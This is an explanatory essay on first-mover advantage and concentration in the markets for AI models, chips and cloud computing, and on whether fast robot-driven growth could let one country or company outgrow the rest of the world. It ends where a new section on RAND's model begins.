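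Established firms with well-known brands did better by slowing down, as did firms trying to gain credibility by working with regulators. An LED bulb that fails can damage a famous name more than an unknown one, and customers will often wait a little for a brand they trust. A well-known firm may therefore be able to let a lesser-known rival go first, learn from it and still take most of the sales. But LED bulbs fit standard sockets, so buyers could easily try another brand. Speed might matter more for products that tie users to one supplier.

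### When a government should step in

If a few firms are going to dominate an industry, a government could support small firms from the start or wait to see how concentrated the industry becomes. Beraja and Buera argue for waiting when the successful firms will be able to produce at a vastly larger scale than the others.

In their model, small firms can enter at any time. Each pays a fixed cost to stay in the industry and has some chance of finding an innovation that sharply lowers its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. If small firms can sell almost nothing before they find such an innovation, they stay only for the chance of becoming large.

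Suppose a small robot maker spends $2 million a year and has a 5% chance each year of becoming large. Staying in the market is worthwhile if becoming large is worth more than $40 million. That value falls as more firms become large, so suppose it is $60 million for the third large firm and $35 million for the fourth. Small firms keep trying until there are three large ones, and then the remaining small firms leave.

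Suppose the government thinks a fourth large firm would be good for buyers. After the third firm has become large, the government can offer each small firm a subsidy of just over $250,000 a year. The expected gain of $1.75 million a year (5% of $35 million) then covers the remaining cost, so small firms keep trying until one succeeds. Subsidizing small firms earlier would achieve nothing, because as many as possible had already entered. Waiting also lets the government learn more about costs and demand before it sets the subsidy.

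When large firms have little cost advantage, small firms are already useful competitors, and a government that wants more of them has to support them throughout. In Beraja and Buera's numerical examples, late subsidies were enough when a small firm's marginal cost was at least twice a large firm's. When it was 1.7 times, the government had to give more support at the start than at the end.

A concentrated industry, such as one that ends up with three large firms, might need no intervention. Small firms ignore the benefit to buyers of having more firms, so too few may enter. They also ignore the profits they take from rivals, and they may stay too long in the hope that others will quit, so there may be too many. These errors can cancel out, leaving about the right number of firms.

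Delaying the subsidy requires the government to keep its word. The prospect of a fourth large firm reduces the value of becoming the third, perhaps from $60 million to $38 million, and small firms might then give up once two firms are large. The government could prevent this by promising a more generous subsidy later. But when the time came, it could save money by paying only the minimum, and firms would foresee that. A government that cannot commit to its promise therefore has to pay some of the subsidy early, although in Beraja and Buera's example most of it still comes late.

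### Have AI firms reached that point?

Beraja and Buera then applied the model to American digital and AI firms that had raised venture capital. They sorted the firms into 155 industries, such as machine learning and consumer payments, and found that the number of firms in almost all of them had peaked only recently. In the median industry, a firm at the 90th percentile by size was about 40 times as big as one at the 10th, compared with 33 times in the American car industry when it had the most firms. They conclude that governments can wait longer with most digital and AI industries than they could have with cars.

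The comparison is too rough to support much of that conclusion. The gap between 40 and 33 is small, and size is measured by employees for digital firms but by cars sold for car makers. The employment data group together all firms with 251 to 10,000 employees, so a company of 300 counts as the same size as one of 9,000. Headcount may also be a poor measure of size for an AI company that spends most of its money on computing. The car data include only about 55 firms at the peak, while Klepper and Simons counted 275. The missing firms were mostly small, and their absence could move the ratio in either direction. Beraja and Buera describe the exercise as a guide to magnitudes because they lack the data on demand and fixed costs needed for a full estimate.

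Many policymakers, especially in Europe, take the opposite view and want to act before concentration becomes irreversible. The European Union's Digital Markets Act follows this approach by setting rules for large online platforms in advance. The case for acting early is strongest where a lead keeps growing. In the model, a firm that enters after the industry has concentrated has the same costs and chance of success as the first entrants had. A real latecomer may face customers who cannot easily switch, a rival with years of production experience, and suppliers already under contract. In Arthur's model, the subsidy needed to win over a buyer grows with every sale the leader makes.

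Web search gives some support to the worry that antitrust action comes too late. Google became the most popular search engine in the early 2000s, but a court didn't rule against it until 2024, when even access to Google's data would probably have done little for Bing. But most users preferred Google, so earlier action might have protected worse products. The Model T's 60% market share also looked unassailable in 1921, and that share fell without any government breaking up Ford.

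Beraja and Buera accept that waiting can fail if the first large firm can block all the others, for example through predatory pricing or defensive patents. The industry then becomes a monopoly as soon as one firm succeeds. They propose that the government prohibit such conduct, or promise to subsidize small firms as soon as it occurs. If the large firm believes the promise, it would see blocking as a waste of money, so the government may never have to pay the subsidies.

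Faster scaling would leave less time to carry out such a promise. In the robot example, twenty small firms each have a 5% chance a year of becoming large, so about one does each year, and the industry reaches three large firms in about three years. If success came ten times as often, that would take less than four months. By comparison, the American government's search case against Google took about five years from complaint to remedies.

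## The market for AI models since 2022

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. A chatbot runs on an AI model, a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the program on enormous amounts of text. Training is slow and expensive, but a finished model can serve another customer as soon as its developer has a computer to run it on. Developers can therefore gain users much faster than car or drone makers can.

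### Products that improve with use

In a data feedback loop, people's use of a product generates data that improve it, and the improvements attract more use. When more drivers use Google Maps, for example, it predicts traffic better for everyone. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, call this across-user learning. They call it within-user learning when a product improves only for the user whose data it learns from, as when a smart thermostat learns that one household likes its rooms warm. An AI assistant can do both if its developer trains the next version on all users' complaints and the assistant remembers each user's projects.

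In Hagiu and Wright's model, two firms compete for the same customers in each period. Each product's value starts at a base level and grows with past use, up to a limit. A firm may sell below cost to get data from customers' use.

Suppose A and B now make AI assistants that cost the same to run. A's is worth $150 a year to each user and doesn't improve with more data. B's is worth only $100 at first but gains $20 with each year of use, until it reaches $200. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, B's assistant is worth about $1,737 per user over all future years and A's is worth $1,500, so B can afford to undercut A from the start and wins the market. If a dollar next year is worth only 50 cents today, B's assistant is worth about $239 and A's $300, so A keeps the market.

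If B's assistant learned as much in a month as it did in a year, B would win even in the second case, because its assistant would be worse than A's for three months instead of three years. This assumes that A's assistant has reached its limit. If it kept improving as fast as B's, B's would stay behind.

With only one of the two forms of learning, the firm that can create more value over time wins in this model, so A's data never shut out a better design. When both forms operate together, A can win with a worse product if everyone expects most people to choose A's assistant. If leaving an assistant next year means losing all it has learned about you, you want to start with the one that most other people will choose, because their use will improve it. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably benefits from this, although anyone can switch to Bing for free.

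In *Data-enabled learning*, a later article on policy, Hagiu and Wright argue that network effects from data tend to be weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock users in. The web-search experiment fits this view, since Google's data would have improved Bing only slightly. Forcing an incumbent to share data can also harm early customers, because a firm that expects to share what it learns has less reason to offer them low prices.

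### Customers who learn to use one model

Customers learn too. A company that builds a product, such as the coding tool Cursor, on another company's AI model has to test how the model behaves, write instructions for it and connect it to other software. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines what happens when this work makes the customer better at adapting the same model, but not a rival developer's.

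Their model has two periods. In the first, the incumbent is the only supplier. It chooses a high or low fee and how open to be, meaning how much it publishes (documentation, tools or even the weights) to help customers adapt its AI model. Openness encourages use, but some of what the incumbent publishes will also help customers adapt the AI model that an entrant offers in the second period.

The customer stays with the incumbent if *kQ* ≥ *η*. Here *Q* is the quality of the application the customer built in the first period, which also determines how much people use the application, *k* is how much the customer learns from that use, and *η* is the incumbent's openness. The customer therefore stays if its experience with the incumbent's model saves at least as much work as the published material would save if it switched to the entrant's model.

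The incumbent's best strategy depends on *k*. With the values that Xu and colleagues use in one of their illustrations, the results are:

| Strength of learning (*k*) | First-period fee | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Customer's choice in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Switches to the entrant |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | Stays |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | Stays |

When customers learn little from using the model, keeping them costs the incumbent too much, so it charges the high fee, publishes everything and lets them leave. When they learn more, it keeps the high fee but publishes much less to make a rival's model harder to adopt. When they learn more still, it cuts its fee. Customers then use the model so heavily that their experience keeps them from switching, even though the incumbent publishes a lot.

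A law that requires full openness can therefore backfire, because an incumbent that can no longer keep its customers has no reason to charge them a low fee at the start. The harm from the higher fee may outweigh the benefit of openness. The incumbent also finds it harder to keep customers who can use their experience with another model.

Xu and colleagues assume that the two AI models are equally capable, but the same kind of learning would also protect A against a better model. Suppose a company would spend $100,000 adapting to the next version of A's model and $400,000 adapting to B's, so switching costs an extra $300,000. If B's model will stay ahead for two years, switching pays when B's advantage is worth more than $12,500 a month. If A will catch up in three months, the advantage must be worth more than $100,000 a month. Rapid progress can thus favor the incumbent, because customers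 have less time to recover the cost of switching.

### When the first to market earns nothing

Setting prices first can be a disadvantage. *Pricing and Competition for Generative AI* (Mahmood, 2024) models two companies that each charge a single price per prompt for every kind of task. The first company to market sets its price, and the second sees that price before setting its own. Users keep prompting until they get a satisfactory answer, so they compare the price of a prompt divided by the chance that it succeeds. In this model, the first company may earn no revenue at any price.

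Suppose company A's model succeeds 80% of the time at both coding and letter writing, while company B's succeeds 60% of the time at coding and 48% at letter writing. If A charges $1 a prompt, its users pay $1.25 per satisfactory answer. B can match that for coders by charging 75 cents a prompt, and for letter writers as well by charging 60 cents. In the economic model, users choose B when the two companies cost the same per satisfactory answer. If there are as many letter writers as coders, then for each pair of one coder and one letter writer, B takes in 75 cents at the higher price and $1.20 at the lower one, so it charges 60 cents and wins both groups. If A halves its price, B does too, so A earns nothing even though its model is better at both tasks.

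If coders made up nine-tenths of the demand, B would leave the letter writers to A, because it would lose more by cutting the price for coders than it would gain from the letter writers. Mahmood's general condition for two tasks is that A earns nothing if the price at which B wins both tasks, divided by the price at which it wins only its stronger one (here 60/75, or 0.8), is larger than the stronger task's share of demand (here 0.5). An early entrant is therefore safest when it far outperforms its rivals in at least one important use.

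The result depends on A never changing its initial price, whereas a real company could respond to B's price cut the next day. Mahmood also leaves out the companies' costs and any data feedback loop, which would give A a reason to go first. Since B wins with a worse model, the result describes a disadvantage of moving first, not a tendency for better designs to win.

### From one leader to several

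OpenAI was the first mover in chatbots, but Google researchers developed the transformer, the design that today's language models are based on. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe OpenAI as the first company to bet on large language models, starting with GPT-1 in 2018.

In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra saw OpenAI as the clear market leader. Its GPT-4, released that March, was well ahead of every other model, and the company had most of the sales. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard based on which of two answers people prefer. OpenAI still ranked first, but its best model had only a 55% chance of beating Google's in a given comparison and a 58% chance of beating Anthropic's. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

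According to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of companies developing language models for reasoning, coding and similar work rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The price of a given quality of model fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The OECD also tracks which models offer the highest quality available at their price. The number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a place there lasts only a few months. A developer that loses its place can regain it with its next release, so turnover does not mean that companies are failing.

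ChatGPT has kept its lead in popularity much better than OpenAI has kept its lead in quality. It had nearly a billion weekly users in July 2026 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*), though OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025. By early November it had 1.2 billion, according to company figures cited in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

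ChatGPT's market share depends on what is counted. Graphite estimated that ChatGPT received more than 81% of all visits to six chatbots, on the web and in apps, in September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). In June, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that its share had dropped below half and that consumers were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini. The two figures are not comparable, so they do not show that ChatGPT recovered over the summer.

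OpenAI's early start probably helped it keep these users. Many people know ChatGPT by name, are used to it and have years of conversations stored there. But ChatGPT's large user base alone does not show that it has shut out a better chatbot. When people prefer one chatbot's answer 55% of the time and the other's 45%, they lose little by staying with either.

Despite OpenAI's large head start with the public, later entrants have done better in revenue than in user numbers. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, began selling its Claude models after ChatGPT's launch. According to its securities filing of November 2026, its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

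### How quickly buyers change models

Businesses often reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests. They pay by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies token purchases on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through a single connection, and on Microsoft's Azure, a cloud service with fewer models and probably more large, established customers.

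On OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at about 50% in early 2025. Google then reached just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took customers from both after releasing a coding model in late August. The ten most popular models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them had existed in February.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, examined three models released in early 2025. Use of each model jumped at once and settled within a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew its users mainly from the previous Claude Sonnet, with no obvious effect on other companies' models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became the most used of the comparable models without an obvious drop in use of the others, so it seems to have brought in new use. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly without visibly displacing its rivals, though Google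 was then offering it free, with limits on use.

While the market is growing this fast, a latecomer can succeed by meeting new demand, without taking customers from rivals.

OpenRouter's data may overstate how readily customers across the whole market switch models. Its customers are disproportionately young software companies, and they chose a service designed to make switching easy. The data also leave out people who use ChatGPT directly.

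The Azure data seem to show much more loyalty. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025. But most of the firms that used several models still sent over 90% of their requests to one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms mostly try out other models without relying on them. In Fradkin's data, by contrast, popular apps drew heavily on several models at once. The difference could be partly because an app has many users, who may each choose a different model.

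However, the Azure figures are a poor measure of loyalty to a developer. They end in June 2025, when almost all widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI. A firm that used two models probably used two of OpenAI's, and a firm that stayed with one model may have had no convenient alternative on Azure.

Buyers also differ in what they need. Programmers on OpenRouter tend to use models close to the best available, while people who want a translation or a role-playing partner use much weaker ones. No model leads in every use, but a single use can be very concentrated. Translation on OpenRouter, for example, nearly had only one supplier. A developer can therefore lose its overall lead and still keep a market that suits its model.

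Fast growth did not protect the leaders on OpenRouter as it protected A in the robot race. Daily use of the platform rose from around 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion between January and April 2025, a rate at which use doubles more than four times in six months. A customer uses up a token immediately, unlike a robot, and can buy the next one from another seller, so the leader's past sales do not reduce later demand. Those sales can still keep customers with the leader through habit, stored data or experience with its model.

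### Why cheap open models have not taken over

An open-weight model, or open model for short, is one whose developer publishes its weights, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are examples. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret. Open models on OpenRouter cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, according to Demirer and colleagues. (A benchmark is a standard test of what a model can do.)

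Yet most customers choose closed models. Demirer and colleagues report that open models' share of tokens was consistently below 30%, although their more detailed figures show it rising from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling to 25% by December. Nagle and Yue (2025) find in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that open models accounted for an average of 20% of tokens on OpenRouter and less than 5% of revenue.

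The best evidence that buyers in the AI market pass over better products comes from Nagle and Yue, who tried to measure how much this costs buyers. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that had an open alternative with both a higher benchmark score and a lower price. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for instance, scored lower and cost more than one of the Qwen models, but customers used it far more. If everyone had switched to the better alternative, average prices would have fallen by about 70% and average scores would have risen by about 14%. Extrapolated to the whole market for 2025, the savings come to $24.8 billion out of an estimated $35.1 billion in spending.

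That total is very uncertain. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market, and other methods of scaling up its figures give savings from $20 billion to $48 billion. The calculation also treats the benchmark score as a full measure of quality. Nagle and Yue present the result as the implicit value that buyers place on everything except price and scores. They list many possible reasons but cannot separate them, though some of the other evidence helps to test them.

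**Switching costs** are unlikely to be the main reason on OpenRouter, where customers can reach every model through the same connection and start using new ones within weeks. Some may still hesitate to redo the work of adapting a model to their product. Customers' move from one Claude Sonnet to the next fits this explanation, but it would also happen if they just liked Claude. Switching costs could matter more for a bank or hospital that has built one model into its own systems.

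In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73%. But Claude was the most used model in both coding apps that Fradkin examined. Both models are closed and come from well-known American companies, so distrust of open or Chinese models cannot explain this. Programmers may have found Claude better at their actual work in ways the benchmark missed, or the apps may have suited it better.

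Even a small difference in quality can justify a large difference in price. Suppose a closed model does a coding task for $1 and succeeds 90% of the time, while an open one does it for 10 cents and succeeds 80% of the time. If each failure costs $20 of an engineer's time, the average cost per task is $3 with the closed model and $4.10 with the open one. If a failure costs only $5, the open model is cheaper. This fits buyers' use of stronger models for programming and weaker ones for role-play. But it cannot explain why buyers would choose a closed model that scores lower than an open one, unless the benchmark is misleading.

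**Trust.** Buyers may want a supplier they can sue if something goes wrong, or worry about sending private data to an unfamiliar company. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Nagle and Yue met organizations that feared foreign agents could read their requests even if the model ran on the organizations' own computers.

Some evidence suggests that the supplier matters even when the model is the same. Many companies run the same open models and sell access to them, often at very different prices. If buyers regarded these companies as interchangeable, the cheapest should get nearly all the business, but Demirer and colleagues estimate that a supplier that charges 10% less sells only about 11% more tokens. Because the weights are identical, the reason may be differences in speed, reliability or buyers' trust, or buyers may not notice the price differences. However, the estimate reflects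 short-term price changes, and OpenRouter's software selects some of the suppliers automatically.

**Inattention.** Some customers may not know that a better model has come out. Nagle and Yue point out that customers could also get part of the savings by switching to newer closed models, so the problem is partly that buyers are slow to leave old models of any kind. They also estimate that if open models disappeared, the people using them would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year for closed models at least as good.

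Unmeasured quality and trust probably account for a good part of the gap, since it persists on a platform that makes switching easy. If so, the closed model is the better purchase for many buyers, even at a higher price. When buyers choose it out of inattention, a better design does lose. But inattention is a weaker barrier than an exclusive contract or a strong network effect, because each customer who notices the better design can switch without waiting for anyone else.

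### Chips and cloud computing

The markets for the computing that model developers need are far more concentrated than the market for models. The OECD reports that in 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Three companies had 74% of the global market for cloud computing, the rental of computers in large data centers. High fixed costs and long development times discourage new suppliers of both.

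Nvidia also has an advantage in software. Since the mid-2000s it has offered CUDA, a system for writing programs that run on its chips. Programmers have built a large collection of tools and tested code for it, and much of that code needs changes before it will run well on another company's chips. This is an indirect network effect like the one that favored popular computers. A rival could make a better chip and still lose the sale because the buyer would have to rewrite its software.

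The barrier is lower for large buyers. Suppose rewriting the software costs $50 million and a rival's chips are 10% cheaper for the same work. A developer that spends $10 billion on chips would save $1 billion, so it should switch. A start-up that spends $20 million would save only $2 million, so it would stay with Nvidia. Some customers have turned to other chips. Demirer and colleagues note that Anthropic uses Amazon's to train and run its models, and the chip company Cerebras sells access to open models that run very fast on its own hardware. Rewriting software should also get cheaper as AI gets better at programming.

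Cloud companies could also limit competition. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to AI developers and sell their own AI products, so they could favor their own models or bundle them with other services. So far they have often sold rivals' models too. Amazon and Google offer Anthropic's, and Microsoft began to do so after mid-2025. But a newcomer would have to spend a huge amount to stop depending on them. The five largest American technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

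AI developers also sign contracts for computing power years in advance. Anthropic's November 2026 filing lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of the company's revenue at the third quarter's rate, though revenue has been growing fast.

Commitments this large could keep out a better model. If chips and electricity are scarce, other developers can't use what one has already reserved, just as B could not build its robot if A had bought all the gearboxes. The same filing suggests that reserving too little computing is expensive. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and blamed it mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A newcomer with no long contracts might have to pay such prices for all its computing.

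The contracts also resemble sunk capacity, so rivals should expect a developer that has signed them to keep its output high and its prices low.

On the other hand, a developer's promise to buy may lead suppliers to build data centers and chip factories that would not otherwise exist, in which case rivals lose little. If customers leave for a better model, the developer still has to pay for what it promised to buy, and it might rent its spare computers to the company with the better model.

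Unlike A's factory, which could make only A's robot, a data center can run any company's model. A developer with plenty of computing power can drop its old design and train a new one based on what a rival has discovered. Long contracts therefore protect the company more than its product. An early entrant may win with the better design even though another firm thought of it first.

### Imitation and open weights

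AI developers learn from one another quickly. Besides the usual spillovers, they can use distillation, which trains a model to reproduce a larger one's answers. Nagle and Yue find that open models catch up with the best closed ones within three to six months, and that the gap has been shrinking. In Mansfield's study, by comparison, imitators had copied 60% of patented innovations within four years.

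When the copy is an open model, companies start competing on price almost immediately. The number of companies offering to run models on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mainly because of newcomers that run open models. At least ten companies offered each of the 14 most widely available open models. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years.

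Publishing the weights can be a good strategy for a latecomer. Korinek and Vipra explain that when Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023, the model was clearly behind the best, and few people would have paid for it. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving the model away, and it gained a following. Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen models but charges customers who want Alibaba to run them. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen by August 2026. Open models can therefore build an installed base of their own, and the OECD warns that this may favor whichever company entered first.

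Fast imitation can also discourage companies from developing the next better design. A developer that spends $1 billion on training and leads for six months must earn that money back before rivals push the price down. A small company with few customers may decide it can't. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that the leading developers' prices barely seemed to cover the cost of running their models.

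Buyers also cannot count on companies to keep releasing open models, because companies publish weights only while it suits them. Meta released its Muse Spark model without downloadable weights in 2026, although OpenAI had moved toward open weights in August 2025 by publishing them for two smaller models.

Developers can slow imitation by restricting who may use their best models. Distillation relies on copying a model's answers, which a rival cannot collect without access to the model. The OECD lists such selective access among the ways leading companies could shut others out. A developer that kept its strongest model to itself would give up some sales, but it could still use the model to speed up its own research.

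## Self-multiplying production and national leads in advanced AI

The factories described so far made cars, solar panels and drones, but not their own workers. If robots could do all the work in a robot factory, a country could use its robots to build more robots, and its workforce would grow as fast as its factories could multiply. A country with an early lead in robots would then also lead in the capacity to build them.

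### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe this process in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a tentative note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They assume AI can already do people's mental work and expect physical work to follow in stages.

At first, AI would direct human workers, watching them through phone cameras and advising each one in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better workers would roughly double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Robots would then replace the human workers. A group of factories could make every machine the group needs, though no single robot would copy itself. Much later, extremely small machines might build things faster still.

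The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a doubling would take about a year with today's machines and plenty of AI to run them.

One estimate of how quickly production could double starts with existing factories. In 2022, American manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of physical capital, such as buildings and machines. If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. AI control might make the factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to between six months and a year. The calculation ignores wages, but Davidson and Hadshar expect running the factories day and night to more than make up for that.

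The other estimate starts from a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive as the average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes the factory already exists. Doubling the number of robots also requires more factories, and building them in weeks instead of years would be very expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year or less because AI would replace costly human engineers and managers. They trust this estimate less than the other, and one line of their appendix gives "a few years" instead.

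Today's prices are a weak guide to an economy in which robots build robots. A robot's work would be worth less than $240,000 once workers were no longer scarce, though the robots would also cost less to build. The factory-based estimate also leaves out mines and power stations, which generally need more capital for each dollar of output. One year is therefore a rough guess that could easily be several times too high or too low.

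The doubling time would also shorten as producers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would then take six months each and the three after that three months each, so nine doublings would take five years and three months instead of nine years. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite within six years, so something would have to stop it. Davidson and Hadshar use animals, which also build copies of themselves, as a guide to the maximum speed. Rats can double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

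Production of humanoid robots is still small. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Another firm counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the total, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Two of them, AgiBot and Unitree, supply about three-quarters of the market. AgiBot had made 20,000 robots in all by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and Unitree had made about 18,000 by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

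Counterpoint's figure was up nearly 300% on the year before, so shipments doubled about twice in a year. That is faster than the first doubling in the industrial explosion, but it doesn't mean that an explosion has begun, because a small industry can grow this fast by hiring people and buying parts from existing factories. None of these counts shows how much of the work the robots did themselves. Even if the total doubled every year, it would take about 13 years to go from 100,000 robots to a billion.

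### When growth speeds up

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson considers what such growth would mean for countries. The scenario begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do essentially all the work people do, including physical work once it has robots.

When two countries grow exponentially at the same steady rate, the ratio between their outputs stays constant. If country A produces twice as much as country B and both grow by 10% a year, A will always produce twice as much. Davidson argues that AGI could make growth speed up, because a country could spend its output on robots and computers that add to its workforce, which would then produce more output to spend. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

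Davidson illustrates accelerating growth with this formula:

*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's initial output and *Y* is its output after *t* years. The growth rate at any moment is a constant *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose A starts with an output of 2, B starts with 1, and *k* is 0.05 for both. A initially grows at 10% a year and B at 5%.

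| Year | A's output | B's output | A's output as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 200 | 2.0 | 101 |

B follows the same path as A, always ten years behind, so it reaches A's starting output of 2 in year ten. A's lead widens because ten years bring more growth the further along the path A gets. Similarly, in the fast race between two robot makers, an unchanged design lag left B much further behind once production sped up.

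The formula gives A infinite output in year ten, so the formula must fail before then. Davidson expects a leader to slow down as it nears the limits of technology, which would let the others catch up. The leader could make its advantage permanent by taking unclaimed resources first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system would have far more energy than all the others. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of the world's output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

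### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

The example treats A and B as closed economies, but countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded freely with one another, they would act like a single economy about three times the size of the American one, and under the same formula they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

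The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Davidson also thinks the United States could exceed half on its own if it led in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight gives a similar figure.

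A country that stopped trading would also have to make everything itself, which no country can do now. Making advanced chips, for example, requires machines from the Dutch company ASML and many other specialized suppliers. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, and argues that a leader might accept this if it grew fast enough. If its output doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

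This works only if the leader loses no larger a share of its output than the others do. Suppose the leader produces 60% of the world's output and loses two-thirds of it, while the rest of the world loses half. Each then produces 20% of the original total, so the leader no longer has a majority. A country that leads in AI but buys its chips and machine tools abroad could be in that position.

Davidson regards copying as the most serious objection. A leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can copy them, as Japan and China did during their decades of rapid growth. When a company sells access to its AI, rivals can train their own models on the AI's answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. When OpenAI announced o1, an AI model that reasons at length before it answers, just one published graph helped others reproduce the method.

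Firms in the leading country would also want to sell abroad. American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries. An American company might sell its AI's services to a German manufacturer, which would use them to build advanced robots in Germany. Those robots would then build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks a leader could outgrow the world only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop copying. The most likely version is a group of allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to shut out authoritarian rivals.

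However, the members of such a group might hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold the group together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, told Davidson that copying would be much less of an obstacle. People leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made the leading country's progress 100 times faster, other countries would still need months or years to copy each product, and it would be obsolete by the time they finished. Davidson answered that if AI can invent things 100 times faster, it should also be able to copy them 100 times faster, since copying is easier.

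Suppose A used to bring out a new kind of robot every five years, and B needed two years to copy one. With AI, A brings out a new robot every 18 days. How far B falls behind depends on how much AI speeds up its copying:

| How much faster B copies | Time to copy one robot | Newer robots A has brought out by then |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 2 years | 40 |
| 10 times | 73 days | 4 |
| 100 times | 7 days | none |

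Kokotajlo had assumed that only one country had superhuman AI, whereas Davidson had assumed that the others had AI nearly as good or could buy the leader's. When Kokotajlo explained his assumption, Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could make copying too slow if AI was improving rapidly enough. But Davidson expected software improvements to run out eventually, after which the followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. If building up industry still took years, they would have time to catch up.

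How much a country gains from having much better AI than everyone else depends heavily on how long its lead lasts compared with how long robots take to double in number. A six-month lead is long enough for six doublings if robots double every month, but too short for even one if they double every year.

The same comparison shows why a single company would find it hard to outgrow the world. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If a company had $1 trillion of that capital and nine months before rivals matched its AI, its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's. If its capital doubled only once a year, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson considered it unlikely that a company would outgrow the world, but later judged it more plausible because the company's AI might improve a great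 deal before the nine months began.

### RAND's model of two competing blocs

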